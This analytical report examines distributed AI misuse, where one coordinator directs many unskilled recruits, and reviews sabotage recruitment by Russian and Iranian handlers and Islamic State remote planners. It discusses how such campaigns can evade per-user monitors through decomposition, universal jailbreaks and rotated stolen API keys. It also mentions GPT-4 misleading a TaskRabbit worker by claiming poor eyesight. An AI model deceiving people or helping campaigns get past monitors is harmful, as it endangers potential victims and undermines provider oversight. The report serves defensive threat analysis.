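# Distributed misuse of AI: one coordinator, many unskilled recruits

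## The threat: one organizer and many unskilled people

In distributed misuse of AI, one coordinator causes harm by recruiting many unskilled people, giving each a task, and relying on AI for the instructions, the coordination or both. The coordinator may be a person, a group or a state service. Recruits may not know what their tasks are for. The AI provides guidance, which means instructions, troubleshooting or planning that replaces skill the recruits lack. A campaign is all the activity that serves one coordinator's goal, across every person and account involved.

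People organized amateurs to cause harm long before AI. A coordinator could always have a crowd repeat an easy task many times, but hard tasks required trained people, who are few and mostly refuse to help. The worry is that a model could reduce the need for trained people by coaching beginners through a hard task or dividing it into easy ones.

Part of this worry applies even without a coordinator. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, argues that computers separated ability from skill. "Script kiddies", who ran attack tools written by others, understood very little, and as the tools spread, the number of possible attackers grew. AI does the same in other fields. On this argument, doctors and engineers could do great damage but almost never do, because their years of training also instil a professional ethic. People who get the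 ability without the training miss that influence. A coordinator gives such people direction by picking the target, setting the date, replacing those who drop out and passing on what worked.

### How this differs from the lone attacker

Most analysis of AI misuse starts from one attacker. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilizational risks from AI, centers its discussion of misuse on how assistance changes the capabilities of "a particular actor". It expresses the answer as a function of a single user's own capability, the AI's capability, and the outside access available to the process.

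*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the lone attacker in the most detail. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set level. This one concerns a "novice", or "lone wolf", defined as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Expected annual damage is the number of attempts per year, times the average chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage a successful attempt does. Safeguards reduce the chance of success because novices lose time from the plot while getting around a model's refusals, and some will give up.

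Several of this model's assumptions fail when a coordinator organizes the attempts. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly, but a coordinator can choose the number and start them all on the same day. They also treat attempts as independent, although recruits can learn from each other's failures. In their model, each novice has to find a way past the safeguards separately, whereas a coordinator can find one and share it with everyone. Finally, a recruit with a small task may need the AI model for only twenty minutes, far less than the two-week minimum.

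Clymer and colleagues simulate the discovery of a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes the model answer any question as if it had no safeguards. With their example numbers, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who needs one month to respond has enough time. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change the rate or spacing of attempts, but a coordinator with recruits already waiting would change both. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and say that cautious numbers can compensate, but this requires knowing whether a higher or lower number is the cautious choice.

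A coordinator with good AI may not need human recruits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on the risks of very capable AI, says one reason to expect more misuse is that AI could give its users both weapons expertise and "a large workforce". This has partly happened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of the company's Claude models, describes individual operators running hacking campaigns against many victims, which would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Recruits seem mostly unnecessary for work done entirely on computers. They remain useful where a task needs someone physically present, a bank account in a real name, or a crowd of real people. Human recruits therefore matter most for physical harm and for online activity that must appear to come from the public.

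### Who uses the AI, and what the recruits know

Where a campaign uses AI determines what evidence is available to the provider, the company that runs the model and can see the traffic to it.

| Who uses the AI | What it supplies | What a provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator only | Planning, splitting up the work, recruitment messages, simple instructions | Traces of the whole plan in one or a few accounts; nothing from the recruits |
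| Recruits only | Step-by-step help and troubleshooting | Many accounts, each with a fragment |
| Both | All of the above | The plan in one place and fragments elsewhere, perhaps at different companies |

Any of these cells can be empty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers who use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, can move their activity offline and outside any oversight. If a coordinator plans with such a model on a private machine and sends recruits to an ordinary chatbot, only the recruits' fragments remain open to oversight.

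What the recruits know matters as much. Some share the coordinator's goal. Some know that the job is illegal but not whom it serves, as can happen in state-sponsored sabotage. Others believe a cover story, such as that they are doing market research or a courier run. Recruits who believe the cover story ask the AI honest questions, so a monitor has no bad intent or evasive wording to find in the conversation. Recruits who know the goal can hide it, but they can also confess it, boast about it or sell it to the police, and that risk grows with the size of the group. Coordinators therefore have a reason to keep recruits ignorant, but ignorant recruits cannot improvise when a plan goes wrong.

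### How small contributions become large harm

In the simplest case, the harms add up. If N people each do harm h, the total is N × h, so 200 people who each cause $5,000 of damage cause $1 million in total. Many recruits will take the money or the instructions and do nothing. If one in ten acts, the same 200 people cause $100,000, and the coordinator needs 2,000 recruits to cause $1 million. AI can increase all three factors, because more persuasive messages bring in more recruits, patient troubleshooting keeps more of them going, and better instructions raise the damage each one does. Broekaret and Clarke, in a Hudson Institute paper on AI and the Islamic State, judge that AI only moderately worsens the likelier scenarios, such as propaganda and operational planning, but add that small efficiencies can compound into large effects. In this calculation, a 20% gain in each of the three factors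 raises the total by 73%. Multiplying the factors overstates the harm if defenders adapt after the first few incidents, and understates it if simultaneous incidents overwhelm responders.

Numbers help in a different way when the task is hard and one success is enough. Let each recruit succeed with probability p. The chance that one recruit fails is 1 − p, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

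1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each of N = 100 recruits has an independent p = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A success rate that looks reassuringly low for an individual can therefore be alarming for a group. If AI guidance raises p from 0.1% to 1%, an evaluator who tests novices individually will still see about 99 failures in 100, but the group's chance of at least one success rises from under 10% to 63%. When p is small, that chance depends almost entirely on the product of N and p, so a coordinator who cannot make recruits more competent can get the same effect by finding more of them.

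That formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and AI guidance is a good reason to doubt that they are. A hundred people who follow the same model's instructions may all make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the guidance contains an error that ruins every attempt, and that p is 2% if it contains no such error. The average recruit still has a 1% chance of success, but the group's chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 43%. If the instructions alone determined whether an attempt succeeded, a hundred recruits would do no better than one.

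In the remaining case, the coordinator splits one job into k parts, all of which must work. If each part works with probability q, the whole job works with probability q^k, which is 8% when q = 60% and k = 5. Each extra part lowers the chance of success, and the drop is larger with amateurs because they fail often. The coordinator can offset this by assigning more than one recruit to each part. If two recruits work separately on each part, a part fails only if both fail, so each part works 84% of the time and the whole job works 42% of the time. With three recruits on each part, fifteen people in all, the job works 72% of the time. Better guidance also helps, since raising q from 60% to 90% increases the chance of success with one recruit per part from 8% to 59%.

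The coordinator still has to divide the job sensibly and combine the results. Decomposition, or splitting a harmful goal into parts that each look harmless, takes some understanding of the goal, though perhaps less than carrying it out. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI models as both coordinator and subordinates. An open-weight model that solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises alone solved 37 to 40% of them when it supervised stronger models, which received narrow tasks without the full context. This is evidence that a coordinator can direct work beyond its own ability, but it is poor evidence about unskilled recruits because the subordinates were more capable than the coordinator.

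### One person with many accounts, or many people

A restaurant owner who wants better reviews can invent fifty customers and write a glowing review for each, or offer a free dessert to fifty real diners who post one. The invented reviews all come from one laptop, on week-old accounts, in one person's prose. The diners' reviews come from fifty phones with years of ordinary history, and share only the restaurant, the week, and maybe a phrase the waiter suggested.

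Computer scientists call the invented customers Sybil accounts, which are accounts run by one operator who poses as many users. The diners are many real people, with their own accounts, devices and identities, who act for one coordinator. The two cases are easy to confuse because both look "distributed" at first glance.

Most of the technical evidence on distributed misuse concerns Sybil accounts, but the threat described here is a crowd of real people. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who "can create arbitrary new accounts". In their test, six people attacked the defence through 1,159 user identities, nearly 200 each. They reused variants of the same attacks across accounts, which helped the monitor catch them. A crowd would have many more people and far fewer accounts per person. Recruits who paste in a script from the coordinator would leave similar repetition, but recruits who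 describe their own problem in their own words might leave very little, and the experiment doesn't show how much.

Stolen accounts are a mixed case. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who used other customers' stolen access keys for a month, rotating among them so that the traffic blended in with that of the real owners. One operator controlled many identities, as in the Sybil case, but each identity belonged to a real customer with a real history, as in a crowd.

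### What providers do, and how to measure it

Providers use several safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Filters, or classifiers, are separate models that score each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page (2026) describes an October 2024 plan to add slower checks, in which a model that is cheap to run scans conversations afterward and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. Providers can also review accounts. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a user who keeps making suspicious requests faces a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in serious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks stop a banned user from simply opening another account.

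These are mostly per-user safeguards, which evaluate each conversation or account separately. Cross-account monitoring combines evidence from several accounts to find a shared purpose or operator. The distinction matters because a ban takes away a lone novice's only identity but removes just one of a coordinator's recruits.

A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Making a monitor stricter usually raises both. Because harmless use far outnumbers harmful use, a small false-positive rate can still affect many people. In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, with a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns at a false-positive rate of 1.47%. At that ratio, a stream with 272 harmful conversations contains 27,200 harmless ones, about 400 of which would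 be wrongly refused.

Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught if the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests. That is reasonable for a single operator, since an investigator may be able to use one account to find the others, and for a crowd in which every part must work and no recruit has a backup. But in a crowd of a hundred where one success is enough, removing one recruit only lowers the chance of success from 63.4% to 63.0%. Where each recruit's harm adds to the total, it prevents 1% of the damage. A monitor can therefore have high recall for campaigns and still provide very little protection, unless the provider can trace the other recruits from the one it caught.

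### Who has described this threat

The companies' own safety policies come close to describing this threat. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but an earlier version, preserved in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, set a threshold for models that could significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The stated reason was that this could greatly increase the number of actors able to do such damage. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* covers both people with minimal expertise and highly skilled actors. These passages mention groups and novices, but not a person who organizes the novices.

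The omission affects how a company interprets its own threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches that level if it gives meaningful help to "novice" actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background). A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, raises the question of whether that means 0.01% of novices or all of them. If 0.01% could succeed with the model's help, a lone attacker would have almost no chance, but a coordinator who recruited about 7,000 novices would have an even chance of at least one success. If the share were 1%, about 70 recruits would be enough. Secretly recruiting 7,000 people with technical training is implausible, while recruiting 70 is only difficult, so it matters a good deal which share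 the threshold refers to.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, includes personalized recruitment among the things AI makes easier, but it emphasizes smaller groups and individuals who can do more, rather than crowds. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to rank conventional attacks alongside chemical, biological and nuclear ones. That would matter here because harms that add up across many amateurs are mostly conventional. Bengio and colleagues discuss novices at length, and separately list decomposition among the ways to get past a model's refusals. Their example spreads innocuous questions over two conversations.

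Brown and colleagues come closest to describing the full threat. Their account has a coordinator and subordinates who each do part of the work without knowing the goal, but the subordinates are software. The closest case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. They worked separately with their own tools, and Anthropic concluded that they belonged to one overall operation. However, they were experienced criminals, and the report does not describe anyone assigning them tasks.

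Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case in which a coordinator recruited unskilled people, gave them AI guidance, and caused a harm they could not have caused without it. The threat model combines elements that different investigators have documented separately, in some cases long before chatbots existed.

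## Recruiting and paying strangers online for sabotage and violence

Recruitment is the best-documented part of this threat, and published accounts of it rarely mention AI. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, courts and police across Europe have linked arson, vandalism, parcel bombs and surveillance to people hired by strangers on messaging apps. Western officials say many of those strangers act for Russian intelligence. The officials told the Financial Times that the Russian services turned to criminals, migrants and the unemployed after European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officers working under diplomatic cover. The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe*, a summary of that reporting, adds that some of the recruiters had previously recruited soldiers in poor Russian regions for the Wagner Group,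 a mercenary company.

### What the counts cover

*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (Julian Lanchès and Kacper Rekawek, February 2026) is one of the few attempts to count the cases. It updates a dataset that the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) keeps with the think tank GLOBSEC, and covers 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators over four years. About 95% of the perpetrators were ordinary citizens with no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Money was the main motive, even for most of those who sympathized with the Kremlin. About 90% acted with at least one other person, contrary to the popular image of a lone "single-use" agent. Eleven were under 18, and the youngest was 16. Forty-four had a criminal record, and around half had travelled to the target country for the job and left straight afterwards.

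These percentages cover only the people investigators identified. Amateurs who film their crimes on their own phones are probably easier to identify than professionals, so the true share of amateurs may be lower than 95%.

The counts also lag behind events. ICCT adds an incident once there is enough evidence to attribute it to Russia, and that evidence often becomes public only when an investigation ends. Of the 41 incidents in the update, 29 came from the period that an earlier report had already covered, up to the summer of 2025. They raised the total for that period from 110 to 139, and 20 of them dated from 2024. An apparent fall in recent months may therefore reflect only unfinished investigations. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, while ICCT has 15 German incidents for all four years. Some of the 320 may have nothing to do with Russia, but how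 many is unknown because the police rarely find the perpetrators.

Counts of sabotage also depend on which acts are included. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that CSIS counted 34 cases of arson or serious sabotage in 2024, up from 12 in 2023 and two in 2022. ICCT's higher total includes graffiti and the photographing of targets.

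### From the first message to the unpaid bill

The first contact is often an advert. OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024) describes how journalists from five news organizations answered one in July 2024, posing as a 26-year-old Estonian land surveyor who needed money. The advert had appeared on Grey Zone, a Wagner-linked Telegram channel with about 550,000 subscribers, and invited Europeans to write to an account called Privet Bot ("Hi Bot"). It included video of burning factories, supposedly the work of earlier recruits, but the fires were unrelated accidents. Grey Zone had advertised the account at least eight times in a year.

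The recruiter asked for a name, a birthday, a location and an identity document, then about military service and past crimes. He was sorry to hear that the surveyor worked alone, because "you can do more with a group". He accepted a forged scan, and in other undercover chats that RUSI describes, recruiters asked only for a passport copy or basic personal details before offering a list of tasks. Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence research centre, told OCCRP that this was "trash fishing", in which few people respond but each attempt costs almost nothing.

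Many recruiters start with a simple job for very little money. The tasks and the pay then grow together, up to major arson or a bombing, a pattern ICCT calls dual escalation. The first job shows the recruiter whether a stranger follows instructions, and it gets the recruit used to taking them.

The Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026) describe one such progression, from minor jobs to arson, in London. Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old who sometimes could not afford to eat properly, did minor jobs for a man he had never met and knew only as "EL". In May 2025 EL asked him to burn a car and then, within days, to set fire to two houses. The car had once belonged to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, who also owned one of the houses. Members of Starmer's family were in bed upstairs in that house. Lavrynovych had not asked whose car it was or why EL wanted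 it burned. The judge named no state behind EL, so the case is evidence of how this kind of recruitment works but not of Russian involvement.

In a single conversation, the Privet Bot recruiter offered $10,000 for burning a military vehicle and the same amount for a murder, rather than building up to such jobs gradually. The only preliminary step was to practise with a petrol bomb in a forest and send a video.

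Recruiters ask for video because they cannot check the work in person. On the night of the car fire, Lavrynovych gave his phone to a helper who had not known what the job was. The helper filmed for two seconds, realized what was happening, and ran off. EL sent Lavrynovych back the next day for more footage, but somebody had moved the car, and EL paid him nothing. Sometimes the pictures matter more than the damage. RUSI reports that after two Moldovans painted Stars of David around Paris for a foreign handler, more than a thousand Russian-linked bots spread the images online.

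For RUSI, Kinga Redlowska, Marta Popyk and Tom Keatinge gathered information on pay mainly from a closed workshop of police, academics and journalists in Warsaw in November 2025, and they acknowledge gaps in the financial data. The offers they report range from a few dollars for graffiti and $400 for installing a camera to $10,000 for murder. Recruiters often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they promise people in Western Europe. They most commonly pay in cryptocurrency, usually without elaborate laundering. In a case linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, three saboteurs each received about $1,000 from the same broker's wallet, so anyone who traced that wallet could have connected them without reading their messages. Cashing out is also awkward. A Canadian teenager who earned about $600 in Bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland had to travel there from Denmark to turn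 it into money he could spend.

Recruits often don't receive the full payment. The 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 got a used car instead of the promised €10,000. A coordinator who plans to use each recruit once loses little by cheating them, and perhaps not much more if the same recruit is useful again. Lavrynovych, for example, readily agreed to burn the houses although he still hadn't been paid for burning a car.

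### The Earl case

The Central Criminal Court's *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025) traces one chain of recruitment from first contact to prison. On 23 June 2023 Dylan Earl, a young cocaine dealer from Leicester, joined a Russian-language Wagner chat on Telegram that had 47 other members. Two accounts soon offered him paid "missions". One was Privet Bot, which also asked him to find like-minded people. The undercover journalists wrote to the same account a year later, before anyone had publicly linked it to an attack.

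The target was an industrial estate in east London where two companies handled aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. On 20 March 2024 Earl offered the job to a contact, Jake Reeves, who passed it to a friend, Nii Kojo Mensah. Mensah brought in two more men, and one of them found a driver. They lit the fire after 11.30 that night while Mensah streamed it live to Earl. Sixty firefighters attended, and the fire caused about £1.3 million in damage. Nobody was hurt, although there were flats five metres from the warehouse wall.

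| Person | Part in the fire | Knew its purpose? | Total sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Took the job from Wagner and passed it on | Yes | 23 years (17 in custody, 6 on licence) |
| Jake Reeves | Recruited Mensah | Only afterwards | 13 years |
| Nii Kojo Mensah | Recruited two men, filmed the fire | Only afterwards | 10 years |
| Jakeem Rose | Lit the fire | Only afterwards | 9 years 10 months |
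| Ugnius Asmena | Found the driver, waited in the car | Only afterwards | 8 years |

The totals for Earl, Reeves and Rose include other offences. The jury acquitted the driver.

A dispute over payment began almost at once. Mensah reported success within twenty minutes, then spent weeks chasing his money. Wagner's side thought the work was clumsy and withheld part of the fee. According to The Moscow Times, the BBC put that fee at £9,000 and said Earl lost some of it because he had not waited for final confirmation. Earl told a psychiatrist he received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. Reeves said he expected £8,000, and Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000, so the men further down the chain seem to have expected far more than Wagner meant to pay. There is no evidence that Mensah ever received his share.

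Even so, the Wagner accounts steered Earl toward a bigger job, which was to attack a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair that belonged to a Russian dissident. Earl and Reeves also discussed kidnapping the owner. Reeves knew by then who the client was, and he tried to recruit Mensah again. Earl told one of his drug customers about the plan. Police arrested Earl on 10 April 2024, three weeks after the fire, and had arrested all the others by August. The judge passed sentence on 24 October 2025, 28 months after Earl joined the chat.

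The fire required hardly any skill, and the judge called it unsophisticated. Instructions from an AI model would probably have added little. Wagner needed willing people near the target, and finding one led to four more.

ICCT lists Earl among its 26 "believers", people with a clear pro-Kremlin stance. The judge thought Earl's pro-Russian remarks may have been role play, and attributed his conduct mainly to "simple and ugly greed". Earl is hard to classify even after a full trial, so the dataset's figures on motive must be fairly rough.

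The judge ruled that an arson can have a terrorist connection even if the person who lights the fire does not know its purpose. She increased the other men's sentences for that connection, but only moderately because they had not known. Elsewhere, according to RUSI, prosecutors often charge recruits only with the visible offence, such as arson or vandalism, and the light penalties do little to deter others.

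### Games, false flags and blackmail

Some recruiters lie to recruits about the task. ICCT notes reports of recruiters who presented jobs to young people as challenges to collect information or deliver items. Recruiters also approach teenagers in video games and on social media and lead them from spreading propaganda to attacks and attempted murder, according to Infobae's *Adolescentes* (2026), which draws on interviews with police and agencies in six countries.

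In a false-flag operation, the coordinator pretends to represent somebody else. After one recruit failed to burn down a house, Russian handlers offered a bounty for it in a white supremacist Telegram group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived in the house. Anyone who took the offer would have thought they were serving their own cause. Russian-backed channels in Britain also posed as far-right groups and offered £100 for a video of vandalism against a mosque and £2,500 for burning a police car. ICCT reports that these channels circulated weapons manuals too. Novices were already getting written guidance along with the job, though they could not ask a manual for help when something went wrong.

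Recruiters can use blackmail instead of payment. In October 2026 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, accused Russia of blackmailing two boys in the Kyiv region, according to InternetUA's *Росіяни вербували підлітків через чати знайомств* (2026). Each boy had gone to Telegram chats to look for a relationship and met someone who appeared to be a girl. She then disappeared, and a man claiming to work for the SBU wrote that she was under arrest for treason. He threatened to prosecute the boy as her accomplice unless the boy agreed to "help the investigation". By the SBU's account, the 17-year-old set fire to several lorries, and officers caught him when he went to burn more. They stopped the 16-year-old before he could obstruct a road.

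Russia accuses Ukraine of nearly the same thing. In July 2026 Russia's Investigative Committee said that investigators had detained 19 people aged 14 to 18 across ten regions, and that Ukrainian intelligence had recruited all of them through Daivinchik, a dating service inside Telegram (Burkova, 2026, *СК возбудил дела о вовлечении подростков в диверсии через чат-бот в Telegram*, in the state outlet Vesti). The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, also accused Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, of enabling terrorism by failing to remove such bots and channels (Meduza, 2026, *FSB says Ukrainian intelligence is recruiting Russians for sabotage*).

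Each accuser is at war with the service it accuses and supplied the evidence for its own story. Russia had a further reason to make its claim, since it was prosecuting Durov and wanted to block the dating service. The stories may be similar because both sides use the method, or because each side drew on the other's press releases.

### Iran and violence as a service

Iran appears to recruit in much the same way. In August 2026, Israeli prosecutors accused two teenagers, aged 14 and 16, of photographing shopping malls and doing other paid tasks for an Iran-linked handler, and of recruiting other minors. Ynet's *Israeli teens accused of photographing malls, recruiting minors for Iranian agent* (2026) reports the prosecutors' claim that the two continued after learning of the handler's connection to Tehran.

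British and American authorities say Iran has ties to Foxtrot, a Swedish gang. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran-linked Foxtrot Network recruiting teenagers for murder attempts* reports that the BBC holds Foxtrot responsible for about 35 murders. *Iran's European proxies* (Isaac, 2026) says that the gang looks for recruits as young as 13 and that one online group, "Samurai Kids", had up to 11,000 members. Most members of such a group will never hurt anyone, but a recruiter needs only a few. In July 2026 a London court convicted a 19-year-old Norwegian who had flown to Manchester and collected two guns for a contract killing. The gang had promised him €25,000 and sent him instructions online, but police caught him before the attack (Népszava, *Irán bűnbandákon keresztül szervez támadásokat Európában, fiatalokat is toboroznak*, 2026).

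The Russian and Iranian campaigns may overlap. ICCT finds surprisingly few Russian incidents in Scandinavia, given how strongly the region supports Ukraine. Based on this gap, it speculates that Russia may have subcontracted work there to Iran, which could use Foxtrot.

Europol, the EU's police agency, calls the wider trade "violence as a service". Albanian Daily News' *Ordering Violence from Abroad* (2026), which carries a Europol statement, describes the chain: an instigator orders and pays for an attack, a recruiter finds someone to do it, and facilitators arrange weapons, transport or payment. Gangs recruit minors because the law treats them more leniently, according to Capacity4dev's *Study on the recruitment of organised crime through AI*, published on a European Commission site.

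Eleven countries take part in GRIMM, Europol's taskforce on this trade. In its first year, to April 2026, they arrested 280 suspects and identified more than 1,400 people and 14,000 accounts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Most Wanted list expands as Europol tackles ‘violence-as-a-service’* (2026). That is about ten accounts per person, so even a group of real people can have many more accounts than members. In October 2026 Europol announced the arrests of five more suspected organizers and recruiters, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026). One of them, a 21-year-old, allegedly taught young recruits to use guns and explosives that he supplied.

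Of GRIMM's first 193 arrests, 84 were of recruiters, 63 of perpetrators, 40 of people who helped in other ways and six of instigators, according to Fudzilla's *Europol taskforce crushes online violence-for-hire gangs across Europe* (2025). Police may have concentrated on recruiters, which would inflate their share. But if recruiting does take more people than carrying out the attacks, gangs have an obvious reason to automate it.

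### How much of the recruiting AI does

A language model could do much of a recruiter's work, such as writing adverts in any language, talking to hundreds of applicants at once and tracking what each has agreed to do. There is little public evidence that anyone has used one this way for sabotage. Neither London judgment mentions AI, and the handlers ICCT and RUSI describe are people.

A Telegram bot is an account with some automated features, which may be as simple as a menu, so it does not necessarily use a language model. Privet Bot let visitors choose a language and country, sent a fixed welcome message and then, OCCRP concluded, handed the conversation to a person. Such a script cannot deal with unexpected questions, whereas a language model writes a new reply each time and can bargain, reassure or change the subject. Outsiders may find it hard to tell a model from a human recruiter,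 so the lack of documented cases of models recruiting people is only weak evidence that there are none.

Capacity4dev's *Study on the recruitment of organised crime through AI* goes furthest in the other direction, concluding that mainstream language models, translation software, deepfakes and voice cloning "do most of the work", alongside open models without safeguards. But its cases include scam centres, drug cartels and human trafficking, and a tool that is central to luring people into a scam centre may matter much less to a gang that recruits through teenage chat groups.

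The strongest evidence comes from related activities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a deceptive employment scheme whose operators posed as job applicants. They used OpenAI's models in automated loops to produce résumés for invented people, with matching work histories and references, and to help them answer interview questions in real time. A fake employer could use the same method.

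Propagandists and fraudsters also automate online conversation. UNITED24 Media's *Kremlin deploys AI bots to flood Telegram with propaganda* reports on 3,634 automated accounts that posted pro-Russian comments between January 2024 and April 2025. The accounts fitted their replies to the discussion, which investigators took as a sign of generative AI. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes one Russian-speaking fraudster who had run a Telegram channel for American conspiracy theorists, with some 17,000 subscribers. From September 2025 he used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini to write his posts and run a chatbot for his followers. Neither operation recruited saboteurs, but together they show that one person can maintain a false identity before a large audience and that software can carry on the conversations.

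Such software would help most with the early steps, when a recruiter sorts through many strangers to find a few who are willing. It would help less with the problems that arose in London, where a helper ran away, the footage was poor and men demanded their money. Somebody would still have to pay the recruits, though a model could send them reminders and assess their videos.

An AI agent, a model that plans and acts through software with little supervision, could also hire people itself. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes an early test in which the model, with researchers' help, got a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out by claiming to have poor eyesight. *When AI Agents Recruit*, an article from a Singapore school of international studies, argues that agents that can divide up tasks and coordinate other agents may be the next problem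 in extremist outreach. This is a forecast, and no recruiter in the cases above appears to have used an agent to hire anyone.

On a marketplace where AI agents hire people for physical errands, photographing a building or delivering a parcel is a normal job, so a coordinator's recruits would need no cover story. But the marketplace would hold the client's account, the payments and the full list of errands. It could then see the whole campaign, while a chatbot company might see only one worker asking for directions.

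## Directing extremist followers from a distance

Extremist movements also get strangers to attack for them, usually without paying them. A follower who believes in the cause may buy the weapon, pay for the travel and accept prison or death, which few people would do for a few thousand euros. The movement's control over such followers depends on its contact with them.

An inspired attacker has seen the movement's propaganda and acts on it alone. A coached attacker exchanges messages with someone in the movement, who offers encouragement, advice and possible targets, but the attacker decides what to do. A directed attacker gets the target and the timing from someone else, sometimes along with money or equipment.

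| Relation | Who chooses the target and date | What the coordinator can do once the attacker starts |
|---|---|---|
| Inspired | The attacker | Nothing, except claim the attack afterward |
| Coached | The attacker, often from suggestions | Encourage, advise, ask for a video |
| Directed | The coordinator | Demand proof of progress, change the plan or call it off, if the attacker cooperates |

Nobody gives an inspired attacker a task, so there is no coordinator to find and no campaign to interrupt.

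Published counts often merge the other two categories. HSToday, a homeland security news site, describes "virtually planned" attacks as those in which the attackers received encouragement, instructions or advice through sustained online contact with Islamic State operatives but had no physical connection to the group, such as having trained with it. This definition includes both attackers who received only encouragement and those who received orders.

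### The Islamic State's remote planners

The best-studied coordinators of this kind worked for the Islamic State, the jihadist group that held large parts of Syria and Iraq from 2014. Thousands of Europeans joined it there, and at first it could send some of them home to attack. *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018) argues that military pressure, intelligence work and tighter security on the Turkish border made sending them back much harder. The group's leaders turned to a team of planners who found local recruits through encrypted messaging apps.

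Sources disagree on how closely the leaders supervised these planners. According to War on the Rocks, a national security site, the planners were part of a hierarchy in which regional commanders got territories that matched their nationality and languages. In *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State’s Virtual Entrepreneurs*, Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens (2017) thought it unclear whether the planners took orders from senior figures or acted on their own.

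The standard count for Europe comes from *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe* (Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal, 2016), which examined 38 plots and attacks linked to the Islamic State between 2014 and October 2016. It found that half of them (19) involved online instruction from members of the group's networks. Another 12 were very probably the work of the group's international operations section and an allied network, and nearly all of those involved returning fighters. The figure of 19 is somewhat uncertain because three of those plots included people who had already fought abroad, and the paper's list describes the instruction in some others as only likely or possible.

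By coincidence, Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens also counted 38 plots and attacks, in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017. At least eight of them (21%) involved digital contact with a remote planner, and six of those eight occurred in 2015. Planners were also involved in six other cases, such as ones in which they helped people travel to Syria, for a total of 14 cases and 19 people.

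The European percentage for remote planning is more than twice the American one, but the two measure different things. The European sample contains only plots with some link to the Islamic State, while the American one also includes people whom the group merely inspired, which lowers the American percentage. However, the American count includes any contact with a planner, while the European one includes only cases in which the planner gave instructions.

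A later count by the Danube Institute, a think tank in Budapest, gives a very different impression. The institute found 100 jihadist plots in Europe between May 2015 and May 2025 that involved at least one migrant, which is fewer than half of all jihadist plots there in that period. It classed 79% of the 100 as the work of inspired "self-starters" and 9% as the work of operatives who had travelled to Europe to attack. In *Military Interventions, Jihadi Networks, and Terrorist Entrepreneurs*, which covers European plots up to 2018, Petter Nesser finds that plots without any contact with a jihadist network are very rare. Both findings could be true, since a person can know other extremists and still plan an attack alone.

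### What the planners did

The most active planners of attacks on the United States were about a dozen English-speaking operatives in Raqqa, Syria, whom the FBI nicknamed "the Legion". The best known was Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker. In the spring of 2015 he began handling Munir Abdulkader, a young man in Ohio who had hoped to travel to Syria. Hussain came close to directing him, persuading him to attack at home instead, giving him the name and address of a soldier to kill, and then suggesting a police station as a second target.

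More often the planners gave encouragement and approval. One New York follower asked Hussain whether a friend's planned suicide attack was religiously permissible, and Hussain said it was. Elton Simpson, who later attacked an exhibition of Muhammad cartoons in Garland, Texas, asked a contact in Somalia to have a dream interpreted. An FBI official described the usual method as motivating people and "showing them a menu of targets", then leaving the rest to them.

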